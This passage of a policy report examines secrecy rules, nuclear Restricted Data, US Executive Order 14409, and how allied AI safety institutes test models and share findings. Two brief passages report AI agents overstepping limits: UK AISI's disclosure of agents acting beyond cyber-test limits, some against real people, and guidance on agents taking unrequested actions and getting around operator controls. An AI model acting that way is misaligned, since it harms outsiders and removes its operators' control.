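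If a document contains both kinds of material, its overall marking is NOFORN. One NOFORN paragraph about the source of the nerve agent report would therefore stop the tester from sending the document to UK AISI, even if Britain could receive the rest. The tester would need to prepare a separate version without that paragraph.

NOFORN is mainly an intelligence marking, and its scope is narrower than people often assume. The Defense Security Service guide, archived in 2012, allowed the Defense Department to use it on non-intelligence information in only two cases, one of them naval nuclear propulsion. More recent guidance, DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, also covers some unclassified nuclear information and advises staff to consider REL TO first. If the tester had written the 40 questions from published chemistry, a NOFORN marking would have had little basis. The choice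 of source material may therefore determine, before anyone runs the test, whether an ally can see the result. An institute that expects to share its findings could build a second test from public sources and compare the scores.

The tester's own agency often can't approve the release. Under originator control, whoever produced a secret decides who else may receive it. The rule is looser within the American government. Since 2010, an agency that receives a new secret has generally been free to pass it to another agency with cleared staff and a need to know, unless the originator has marked it as requiring approval. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON for this. Recipients who use marked information in a new document must copy the marking into it, unless the originator agrees to remove it.

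The Obama administration's order is stricter about sharing with foreign governments. Sharing another agency's secret with them usually requires that agency's consent, although a law, a directive or the president can also authorise it. In the example, the American centre can ask, but the intelligence agency decides whether UK AISI may see anything taken from its report.

A report that draws on several agencies' secrets needs permission from each of them. Suppose there are four agencies, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to release its part, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These probabilities are invented, and the agencies' decisions would probably be correlated, which would raise the figure. The calculation still suggests that a report can be hard to share even if every agency is fairly willing.

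Originator control also protects allies. American agencies must protect foreign secrets at least as strictly as the government that supplied them does, and the order presumes that leaking them would damage national security. If UK AISI contributed a secret finding to the American report, Britain would expect a say in whether the Americans could show that finding to Japan. Two governments can therefore each have a veto over part of a joint report.

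In an emergency, agency heads may disclose a secret to people who are normally ineligible, even without the originator's approval, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. They must report the disclosure to the originator promptly. In this exception, the order refers to "individuals" and does not mention foreign governments, but an American official who wanted to warn Britain of an attack in progress could reasonably argue that it applied. It would be much harder to justify sending test results about an attack that might happen next year.

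### Nuclear secrets

Under the ordinary system, information is secret only if an official decides it should be, but nuclear weapon information is secret until officials decide otherwise. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category for it called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

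Because the definition starts from "all" information, American officials have interpreted it to include information that nobody in the government created. The reference article *Born secret* notes that this doctrine can make it a crime to discuss information that is already public, and that the Energy Department has called the doctrine controversial. The courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

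Taken literally, the doctrine would make a correct weapon design secret as soon as an AI model wrote it, even on a private company's computer with no official involved. A court probably would not go that far. The consequences are clearer for government tests, where the answer key, the model's correct answers and the grader's comments can all be Restricted Data without anyone deciding to classify them. Only the Energy Department can remove the label, and the secrecy never ends automatically. Under the eCFR rule, officials should also avoid mixing Restricted Data with other secrets where they can. A report on a model's chemical, cyber and nuclear abilities would therefore be easier to share if the nuclear part were a separate document.

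Britain has an unusual advantage here because the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 lets the two governments exchange secret information about the design, development and manufacture of nuclear weapons and about submarine reactors. Congress had amended the Atomic Energy Act that year to allow such exchanges with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons. Some provisions originally needed periodic renewal, but the two governments extended the agreement indefinitely in 2024.

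In principle, American specialists could use the agreement to show cleared British specialists the answer key to a nuclear AI test, if they first established that the exchange served the agreement's defence purposes. British nuclear weapons experts would be more natural recipients than UK AISI, and Britain could not pass the information to a third country without American permission.

No other member of the Network has a comparably broad agreement with the United States. Under narrower agreements, NATO allies can receive certain nuclear information for defence planning, and Australia can receive information about submarine propulsion. These agreements would not ordinarily cover the weapon design questions in an AI test. France has its own nuclear weapons, so its experts could write and grade a serious test without American help. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would largely have to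 take the result on trust.

### British and European rules

Britain has three levels of classification: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL covers most everyday government work, and staff add SENSITIVE if a leak would be more harmful. They can also restrict material to British readers with the marking UK EYES ONLY. Government policy sets the levels, while the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain damaging disclosures a crime, including some disclosures of confidential information that Britain obtained from another state. A UK AISI finding marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE would not count as classified in the American sense, but it can still be kept from the public, and an American partner who receives it may face limits on who can read it.

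The lowest of the EU's four classification levels is RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED. The European AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, is part of the European Commission and follows the Commission's security rules. Under those rules, the Commission can normally give classified information to a government outside the EU only if there is an agreement or arrangement on protecting secrets and the originator consents. If a member state supplied the information, the Commission has to ask that state. Member states also have national secrets, so the French institute may know things that it can't tell the AI Office. The EU's AI Act also requires regulators to protect companies' trade secrets and other confidential information, whether or not it is classified.

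### Who tests what in the American government

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided AI testing between agencies. It made US AISI the main contact for companies and put it in charge of voluntary tests of unreleased models. It directed the NSA to develop classified cyber tests and the Energy Department to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department was to do this mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

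It is unclear whether the memorandum still binds anyone. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, still connects the TRAINS taskforce with the memorandum, but that sentence dates from the taskforce's launch in November 2024, so it is weak evidence that the memorandum remains in force. In any case, the American centre is still the companies' main contact and the NSA still leads on cyber, roughly as the memorandum divided the work.

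The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024, in a secure government environment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had also built a classifier, a program that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones about subjects like power stations and medicine. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see it.

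This is a useful precedent for sharing with allies, because government experts used secret knowledge to produce a list that people without access to the secrets could use. It has limits, though. The list helps a company recognise dangerous conversations, but it would not let an ally check how well a model can design a weapon.

TRAINS brings many of these agencies together. Its founding members also included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. They work on test methods, joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harmful things. Their subjects include nuclear, biological and chemical security and conventional military capabilities.

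People from these agencies can also take part in the centre's own tests. NIST reported that the agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. Testing on a company's ordinary servers would disclose secret questions to anyone at the company who could read the records.

The taskforce probably makes American tests better, since a chemist at the centre can use what the intelligence agencies know about real attackers. It also makes the results harder to share, because each agency that contributes a secret becomes another originator whose permission the centre needs. The centre could share a larger proportion of what it knows with UK AISI if it relied only on its own staff and public sources.

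### What Executive Order 14409 changes

Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), supplemented these rules with a process whose two main parts are a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models.

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order calls for no equivalent test in biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. A model that could give a novice a great deal of help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition of a covered frontier model. Findings about such a model would still go through the centre, TRAINS and the relevant departments, but the order does not make anyone responsible for deciding when they are serious enough to act on.

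For cyber, the NSA director makes that decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and can consult others at the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War. The Commerce Department isn't on this list. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the benchmark and the framework, and consult Commerce through the director of NIST. UK AISI's natural partner in Washington, the centre inside NIST, therefore has no guaranteed part in the classification decision.

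The threshold is also set through the classified process, because the order leaves the officials who run the benchmark to determine how capable a model has to be. UK AISI has published Mythos Preview's scores, but a British official without access to the American threshold can't tell whether a similar model would fall above or below it. Britain could learn that the NSA director had designated a model and still not know which results had qualified it.

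Under the order, the agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't define who counts as a researcher or when sharing is appropriate, which leaves the decision almost entirely to officials. They have good reasons to want some flexibility, because a developer needs to know about weaknesses in its own model and a defender may need to know what kinds of attack to expect.

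The order does not mention allied governments. Officials can still send an assessment to Britain under the ordinary rules, with the originator's consent. But sharing with developers has priority, because the order tells agencies to consider it and gives no such instruction about allies. An overworked official who never prepares a British version has not neglected any duty under the order.

Developers can use the framework to give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, ask whether the model meets the threshold, and work with officials to choose the "other trusted partners" that receive it next. Earlier drafts set the government's early access at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The stated purpose of the partners' early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure,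 such as banks and hospitals.

It is unclear where an allied institute fits into this sequence. If UK AISI is one of the "other trusted partners", American officials could have the model for up to 30 days before British testers, and would also have a say in whether the British received it early. If it is not, the order leaves the developer to decide on UK AISI's access. The White House's request in September that companies withhold new models from British testers suggests that at least some officials wanted the American review to come first.

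### The unpublished framework

The agencies had to design the framework by 1 August. Three days later, companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended a meeting in Washington to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the document and that only participating companies would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the administration had finalised the framework in August but still had not published it.

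On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the framework's legal authority. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it asked for quick disclosure because the records' value "is measured in weeks". The government handed over 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

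On 30 October the government refused to release the central documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small outlet that worked from the government's letter and its list of the withheld records. The list covers 30 records with 60 pages in total:

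| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

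The national security ground applies only to properly classified information, so the government was in effect claiming that the framework is classified. The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret, so the classification level is unclear.

The refusal doesn't show that the framework was already classified when the companies reviewed it in August. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, as long as the agency has not officially released it to the public and a senior official is personally involved. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds were valid.

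There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of such a framework secret. A hostile government could learn from a precise threshold which abilities the NSA worries about, and hackers would know from a list of trusted partners where to look for an unreleased model. Disclosing the procedure, including the deadlines, the rules for appeals and the agencies responsible, seems less dangerous. The procedure is also what allies need most urgently. British officials can't fit their own testing around an American review without knowing when it starts, how long it normally takes and who can grant an exception.

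### The developer's confidentiality terms

The government withheld the 28 messages partly for national security and partly because, it said, it had derived the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. Even if a court rejected the national security ground, the second ground could still keep the names from the public.

Developers give institutes access to their models under agreements that limit what testers may disclose. The limits can cover the model's design, its unreleased abilities, flaws in its safeguards and the test results themselves. Executive Order 14409 makes the US government's access subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. American law also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work unless they are authorised to do so.

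A security clearance does nothing to get around a contract. In the example, suppose the tester had used only published chemistry, so that nothing in the report was classified. UK AISI might still be unable to see it, because the developer had given the model to the American centre and nobody else. Which permission the British tester needs depends on both kinds of restriction:

| | No confidentiality terms restrict sharing | The developer's terms restrict sharing |
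|---|---|---|
| **Unclassified result** | The institute can share it | The developer must agree |
| **Classified result** | The originators must agree, or a higher authority must approve | Both permissions are necessary |

Commercial confidentiality can be broader than state secrecy. Officials are not allowed to classify a result merely because it would embarrass somebody or help a competitor, but a company can want a bad result kept private for these same reasons. An institute with no legal power to demand access cannot easily refuse a company's confidentiality terms, because the company can respond by withholding its next model.

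Contracts are much easier to change than classifications. A developer can waive its own terms by email, and it can usually give its own unclassified test results directly to UK AISI without involving the American centre. But it cannot waive the classification of an assessment it receives from the American government. Its cleared staff may then know exactly what worries the NSA and be forbidden to tell the British testers examining the same model.

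Institutes could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on sharing terms with the developer before testing begins. An access agreement could name the partner institutes that may receive unclassified results and specify which details the developer wants removed before they are shared. The developer would then have to raise any objections to sharing before anyone knew whether the results were embarrassing.

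## National-security missions of the institutes since 2025

Whether an institute asks a developer for such terms depends on what its government wants from it. Since the start of 2025, Britain and the United States have both redefined their institutes around national security, but in different ways, and most of their partners in the Network run a different kind of institute altogether. Four questions bring out the differences:

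1. Whom does the institute serve?
2. Which harms does it cover?
3. What power does it have over developers?
4. To whom does it owe its findings?

Whom an institute serves affects what it does with a finding. Suppose three institutes test a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen. An institute that serves a regulator will want to know whether the developer has broken the law. One that serves the security services will want to know who might use the model, and may tell nobody else. One meant to help its national industry will probably tell the developer first. All three could measure the same uplift and still give an ally quite different advice.

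### The American centre

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre was to be the industry's main contact in the government. It would test for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. It would also track international competition in AI and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty is awkward for the Network because the EU AI Office, one of the centre's partners there, regulates AI companies, many of the largest of which are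 American.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Writing in July, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute was continuing its core mission under a new name.

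Both were partly right. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that people had expected the centre to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but that it had carried on testing. Its stated priorities did change, however. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
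- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of the five explicitly mentions the danger that an American model might pose to the public, although "secure deployment" could include it.

Some older safety concerns have since returned as security concerns. In October 2026, the centre, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's controls. AI safety researchers were worried about such incidents long before the centre changed its name.

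The centre became CAISSI in autumn 2026, in line with President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists almost the same duties, word for word, as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. The centre can also take part in classified work through TRAINS. Its unclassified results are easier to share with allies than classified ones, but other agencies may hold the most alarming results.

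The centre's official mandate has therefore barely changed since 2025, but its actual position has become much weaker, partly because of money. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff, which would leave the American centre with perhaps 30 people.

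The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. According to Transformer, this was partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after about three months, with no public explanation (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

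The government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shows how little influence CAISI had. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders in which CAISI's evaluations counted for little. No law requires federal officials or developers to listen to CAISI.

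In mid-2026, the House science committee was considering the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's duties into law and double its regular budget to $20 million. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million.

In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously and said the conversations were continuing, so the arrangement may not be final. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, which still formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department. An allied institute that receives an assessment from the centre now has to consider whether the White House had a say in the wording.

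### The American halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The pause was to last while the government implemented the order, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came as officials grew more concerned that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

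Officials were also competing for control of AI testing. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some people in the administration thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Such a dispute can lead to secrecy even if nobody has identified a dangerous disclosure, because the agency that publishes the findings gets the public's attention.

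Most descriptions overstate how complete the halt was. On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's report, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Six days later it published its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3. The centre has continued to publish guidance on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to uplift testing on 24 November, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027.

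Both assessments were of Chinese models. CAISI's published report on Kimi K3 compares the model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group, without naming them. So the halt seems to apply mainly to findings about American models.

The fear of misuse does not explain this pattern very well. CAISI said publicly that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, that its safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on American models did. An attacker could download GLM-5.2 and run it without anyone monitoring its use. CAISI's assessment would therefore be more useful to an attacker choosing a model than a score for an American model behind a company's safeguards.

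One better explanation is competition with China, since a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses serves CAISI's mandate, while a report on an American model may embarrass a company that CAISI is supposed to help. Another is confidentiality. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it often tests American models before release, under agreements with their developers. The evidence doesn't show which matters more.

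The halt had critics in the president's own party. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and developers. He cited CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws. The exception for Chinese models addresses part of his complaint, because the centre can still do this kind of work.

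In August, Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had already called for more money and support for the centre. The administration finalised its testing framework that month, but in November the Associated Press was still describing the pause. Either officials count later work as part of implementing the order, or the pause has continued after its stated purpose was met.

The loss affects some allies more than others. UK AISI can test many American models itself and may receive CAISI's results privately. Most other members of the Network have no such access, so they have lost one of their few independent sources of information about American models.

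### The British institute

Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States renamed its own. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech would not be a focus. Kyle also announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

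The institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it also works on the manipulation of human behaviour and on whether models act differently when they recognise a test, neither of which is obviously a matter for an intelligence agency. The institute mostly gave up subjects such as bias, which matter a great deal to the public but have little to do with dangerous-capability findings.

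The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. Some of its posts require security clearance, so it can hold British secrets and, if the originator agrees, American ones.

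Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access to models depends on developers' goodwill. Changing that would require legislation. The government has tried to make the goodwill more dependable through written agreements. According to UK AISI, the government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. These commitments did not prevent a 17-day interruption in the institute's early access to American models in autumn 2026.

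Even with access, the institute sees only part of what the company knows. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers are not told how developers train the leading models. They can measure what a model does but may struggle to explain why or predict what the next model will do.

In return, the institute offers developers expertise. The government has put £360 million (about $480 million) into the institute, and staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many of them turned down far larger offers from AI companies. Offering expertise works as long as developers want the help, but it gives the institute little leverage over a developer that would rather not know what testing would find.

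UK AISI has continued to name American models publicly since the American halt. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed 19 cases of agents acting beyond the limits of its own cyber tests, found in 10 of 122 test runs (UK AISI, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's list of publications. The report could embarrass both the institute and two companies whose goodwill it depends on, so it is fairly strong evidence that a security mission doesn't have to end publication.

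### Europe

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers in the Network. It oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including major threats to public health or safety. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

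Developers must document how they trained the model, and British testers do not receive this information. But the powers apply only to models that a company places on the European market, so a developer could avoid much of the office's scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model out of Europe.

The code of practice that accompanies the act names four systemic risks that developers have to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office can therefore examine weapons-related risks, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help that included testing for them. The office can hold EU secrets and compel a company to explain a model's biological abilities. But the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the office has no intelligence service of its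 own, so it has to ask the member states what terrorists are trying to do.

The French government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. It is a partnership of existing bodies, with no separate legal structure or regulatory power. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, runs it with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA's members include the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory.

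The defence secretariat also oversees France's rules on protecting defence secrets, so INESIA should have little trouble finding cleared people and secure rooms. It is much less clear whether INESIA tests models' ability to help with biological or chemical weapons. Its cybersecurity member has expertise in cyberattacks, and the French government has nuclear specialists outside INESIA. Unlike the AI Office, INESIA can't require developers to give it access to their models.

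### The other members

The remaining six members mostly do research and civilian testing, and none has a public record of weapons-related testing comparable to the British or American one. Their institutes do have some relevant experience from joint exercises on the cyber abilities of AI agents.

Japan's institute has the broadest connections of the six, with links to ministries and agencies that include the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry. The government founded it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on cooperation and sets no penalties. A separate law that took effect in May 2025 extended security clearances to sensitive economic information, which gives Japan a better way to clear technical experts. No public source establishes that the institute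 itself handles classified AI findings.

South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The science ministry, rather than the institute, enforces these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a leading AI company. The law excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

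Canada's institute, also abbreviated CAISI, dates from November 2024. It belongs to the innovation ministry and funds much of its research through civilian bodies. Its initial budget was C$50 million over five years (roughly US$7 million a year), not far below the American centre's $10 million. Australia joined the Network before it had an institute. In November 2025 it announced one within its industry department, with A$29.9 million in funding. The New York Times reported the opening of an Australian centre in 2026, after Leung visited to advise the government.

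Despite their small AI institutes, Canada and Australia have an advantage as members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes Britain, New Zealand and the United States. Their intelligence agencies can receive secret American findings through established channels, even if their AI institutes have never seen a classified document. The problem is then within each government, because the officials who receive the findings may not be the ones who understand the tests.

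Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. A university is better suited to open research than to keeping secrets, so Singapore's security agencies would be more likely to handle a classified finding. Kenya had no dedicated testing institute when it helped found the Network, and took part through its digital ministry. Kenya would depend almost entirely on partners to assess a dangerous model.

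### The institutes compared

The first table applies the four questions to all ten members. For the smaller institutes, the "Owes findings to" entry is the parent body, because their rules on reporting dangerous findings are unclear from public information.

| Member | Serves | Harms covered | Power over developers | Owes findings to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISSI) | Commerce Department and industry | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; adversaries' AI | None; voluntary agreements | NIST and Commerce; the White House informally |
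| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | Ministers and security agencies | Weapons, cyber, crime, manipulation, model behaviour | None; voluntary agreements | Science and technology department |
| European Union (AI Office) | European Commission | Systemic risks, including weapons and cyber | Can demand documents and access, and impose fines | European Commission |
| France (INESIA) | Prime minister's office and economy ministry | Security and reliability | None | Defence secretariat and economy ministry |
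| Japan | Several ministries | General AI safety | None | Parent agency and ministries |
| South Korea | Science ministry | General AI safety | Ministry can investigate and fine | Science ministry |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | General AI safety | None | Innovation ministry |
| Australia | Industry department | General AI safety | None | Industry department |
| Singapore | Government digital agencies | General AI safety | None | Government sponsors |
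| Kenya | Digital ministry | General AI policy | None | Digital ministry |

The second table covers secrets and weapons-related testing, including cyber. "Unclear" means that public information does not settle the matter.

| Member | Can the institute hold classified material? | Does it test for weapons-related risks? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, with other agencies | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
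| European Union | Yes, under Commission rules | Has the power; relies partly on contractors |
| France | Very likely, through the defence secretariat | Cyber likely; biological and chemical unclear |
| Japan | Unclear | Some cyber; otherwise unclear |
| South Korea | Unclear | Some cyber; otherwise unclear |
| Canada | Unclear; its intelligence agencies can | Some cyber; otherwise unclear |
| Australia | Unclear; its intelligence agencies can | Some cyber; otherwise unclear |
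| Singapore | Unlikely at the university | Some cyber; otherwise unclear |
| Kenya | Unclear | No sign of its own programme |

Few institutes have both legal power over developers and access to secret intelligence. The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate but knows little about attackers, while UK AISI can learn about attackers from the intelligence agencies but relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. An alliance with both kinds of member could in principle cover both weaknesses if the members were allowed to share what they learned.

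### Does a security mission help?

Supporters of security missions argue that testers need to know about real threats, such as the step at which a particular group failed to make a nerve agent. This argument is convincing, and it applies to almost any institute that wants to test whether AI can help people make weapons.

The claim that a security mission also brings influence has weaker support. UK AISI seems influential. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That comparison may understate the American contribution, because CAISI could have reported problems privately, and it did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Still, both institutes had security missions during this period, and only one had much influence. UK AISI's larger budget and closer links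 with the rest of its government more plausibly explain its influence.

Those links complicate the criticism of the new American reporting line. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised a similar concern in June about the administration's susceptibility to outside interests. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The British example gives their view some support, since Leung works for both the institute and the prime minister.

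UK AISI still publishes results about named American models, so outsiders might notice if it privately told ministers that a model was safe while its published scores suggested otherwise. CAISSI, by contrast, has moved closer to the White House and lost most of its freedom to publish on American models, which leaves outsiders much less to check. There is no public example of the White House changing one of the centre's findings, but under the present arrangement such a change might not have become public.

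A security mission is a poor reason for withholding every assessment of an American model. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the American government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. A score for an AI model, published without further detail, is little more help to someone building a weapon than a crash-test rating is.

UK AISI's record is limited evidence because outsiders can't count the reports it decided not to publish. Its incident report shows that it will publish embarrassing material, but is weak evidence of how it would handle a frightening biological result.

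The United States may next decide where to put the centre. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Department of War, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The bill before the science committee would order a study of moving it out of NIST. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, so a move there could well improve the tests, but it would probably make the results harder to share with allies. A better-funded centre that stayed in the Commerce Department and kept running unclassified tests might be a more useful partner for UK AISI.

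## What the institutes share with one another

Allied institutes have published a good deal of joint work since 2024, but most of it would be little help to a government deciding what to do about a dangerous model. An institute can share at four levels:

1. methods, such as testing software, scoring rules and advice on elicitation
2. results on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics or hacking puzzles that are already public
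3. results on dangerous capabilities, such as a score showing that a particular model can take over a corporate network
4. the evidence beneath those results, such as the test questions, the model's outputs and the record of what the testers tried

Nearly all the exchanges on the public record involve only methods or harmless tasks.

### A promise to share "as appropriate"

In April 2024, before the Network existed, British and American ministers signed a memorandum that let their two institutes share researchers and information, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*. The memorandum does not show what information the institutes exchanged.

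The Network's ten members agreed on a mission statement when they met in San Francisco that November. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), they committed to share research findings, the results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate". Domestic test results can include dangerous-capability findings, so the commitment as written went well beyond methods. But "as appropriate" set no minimum and left each government to decide what to share.

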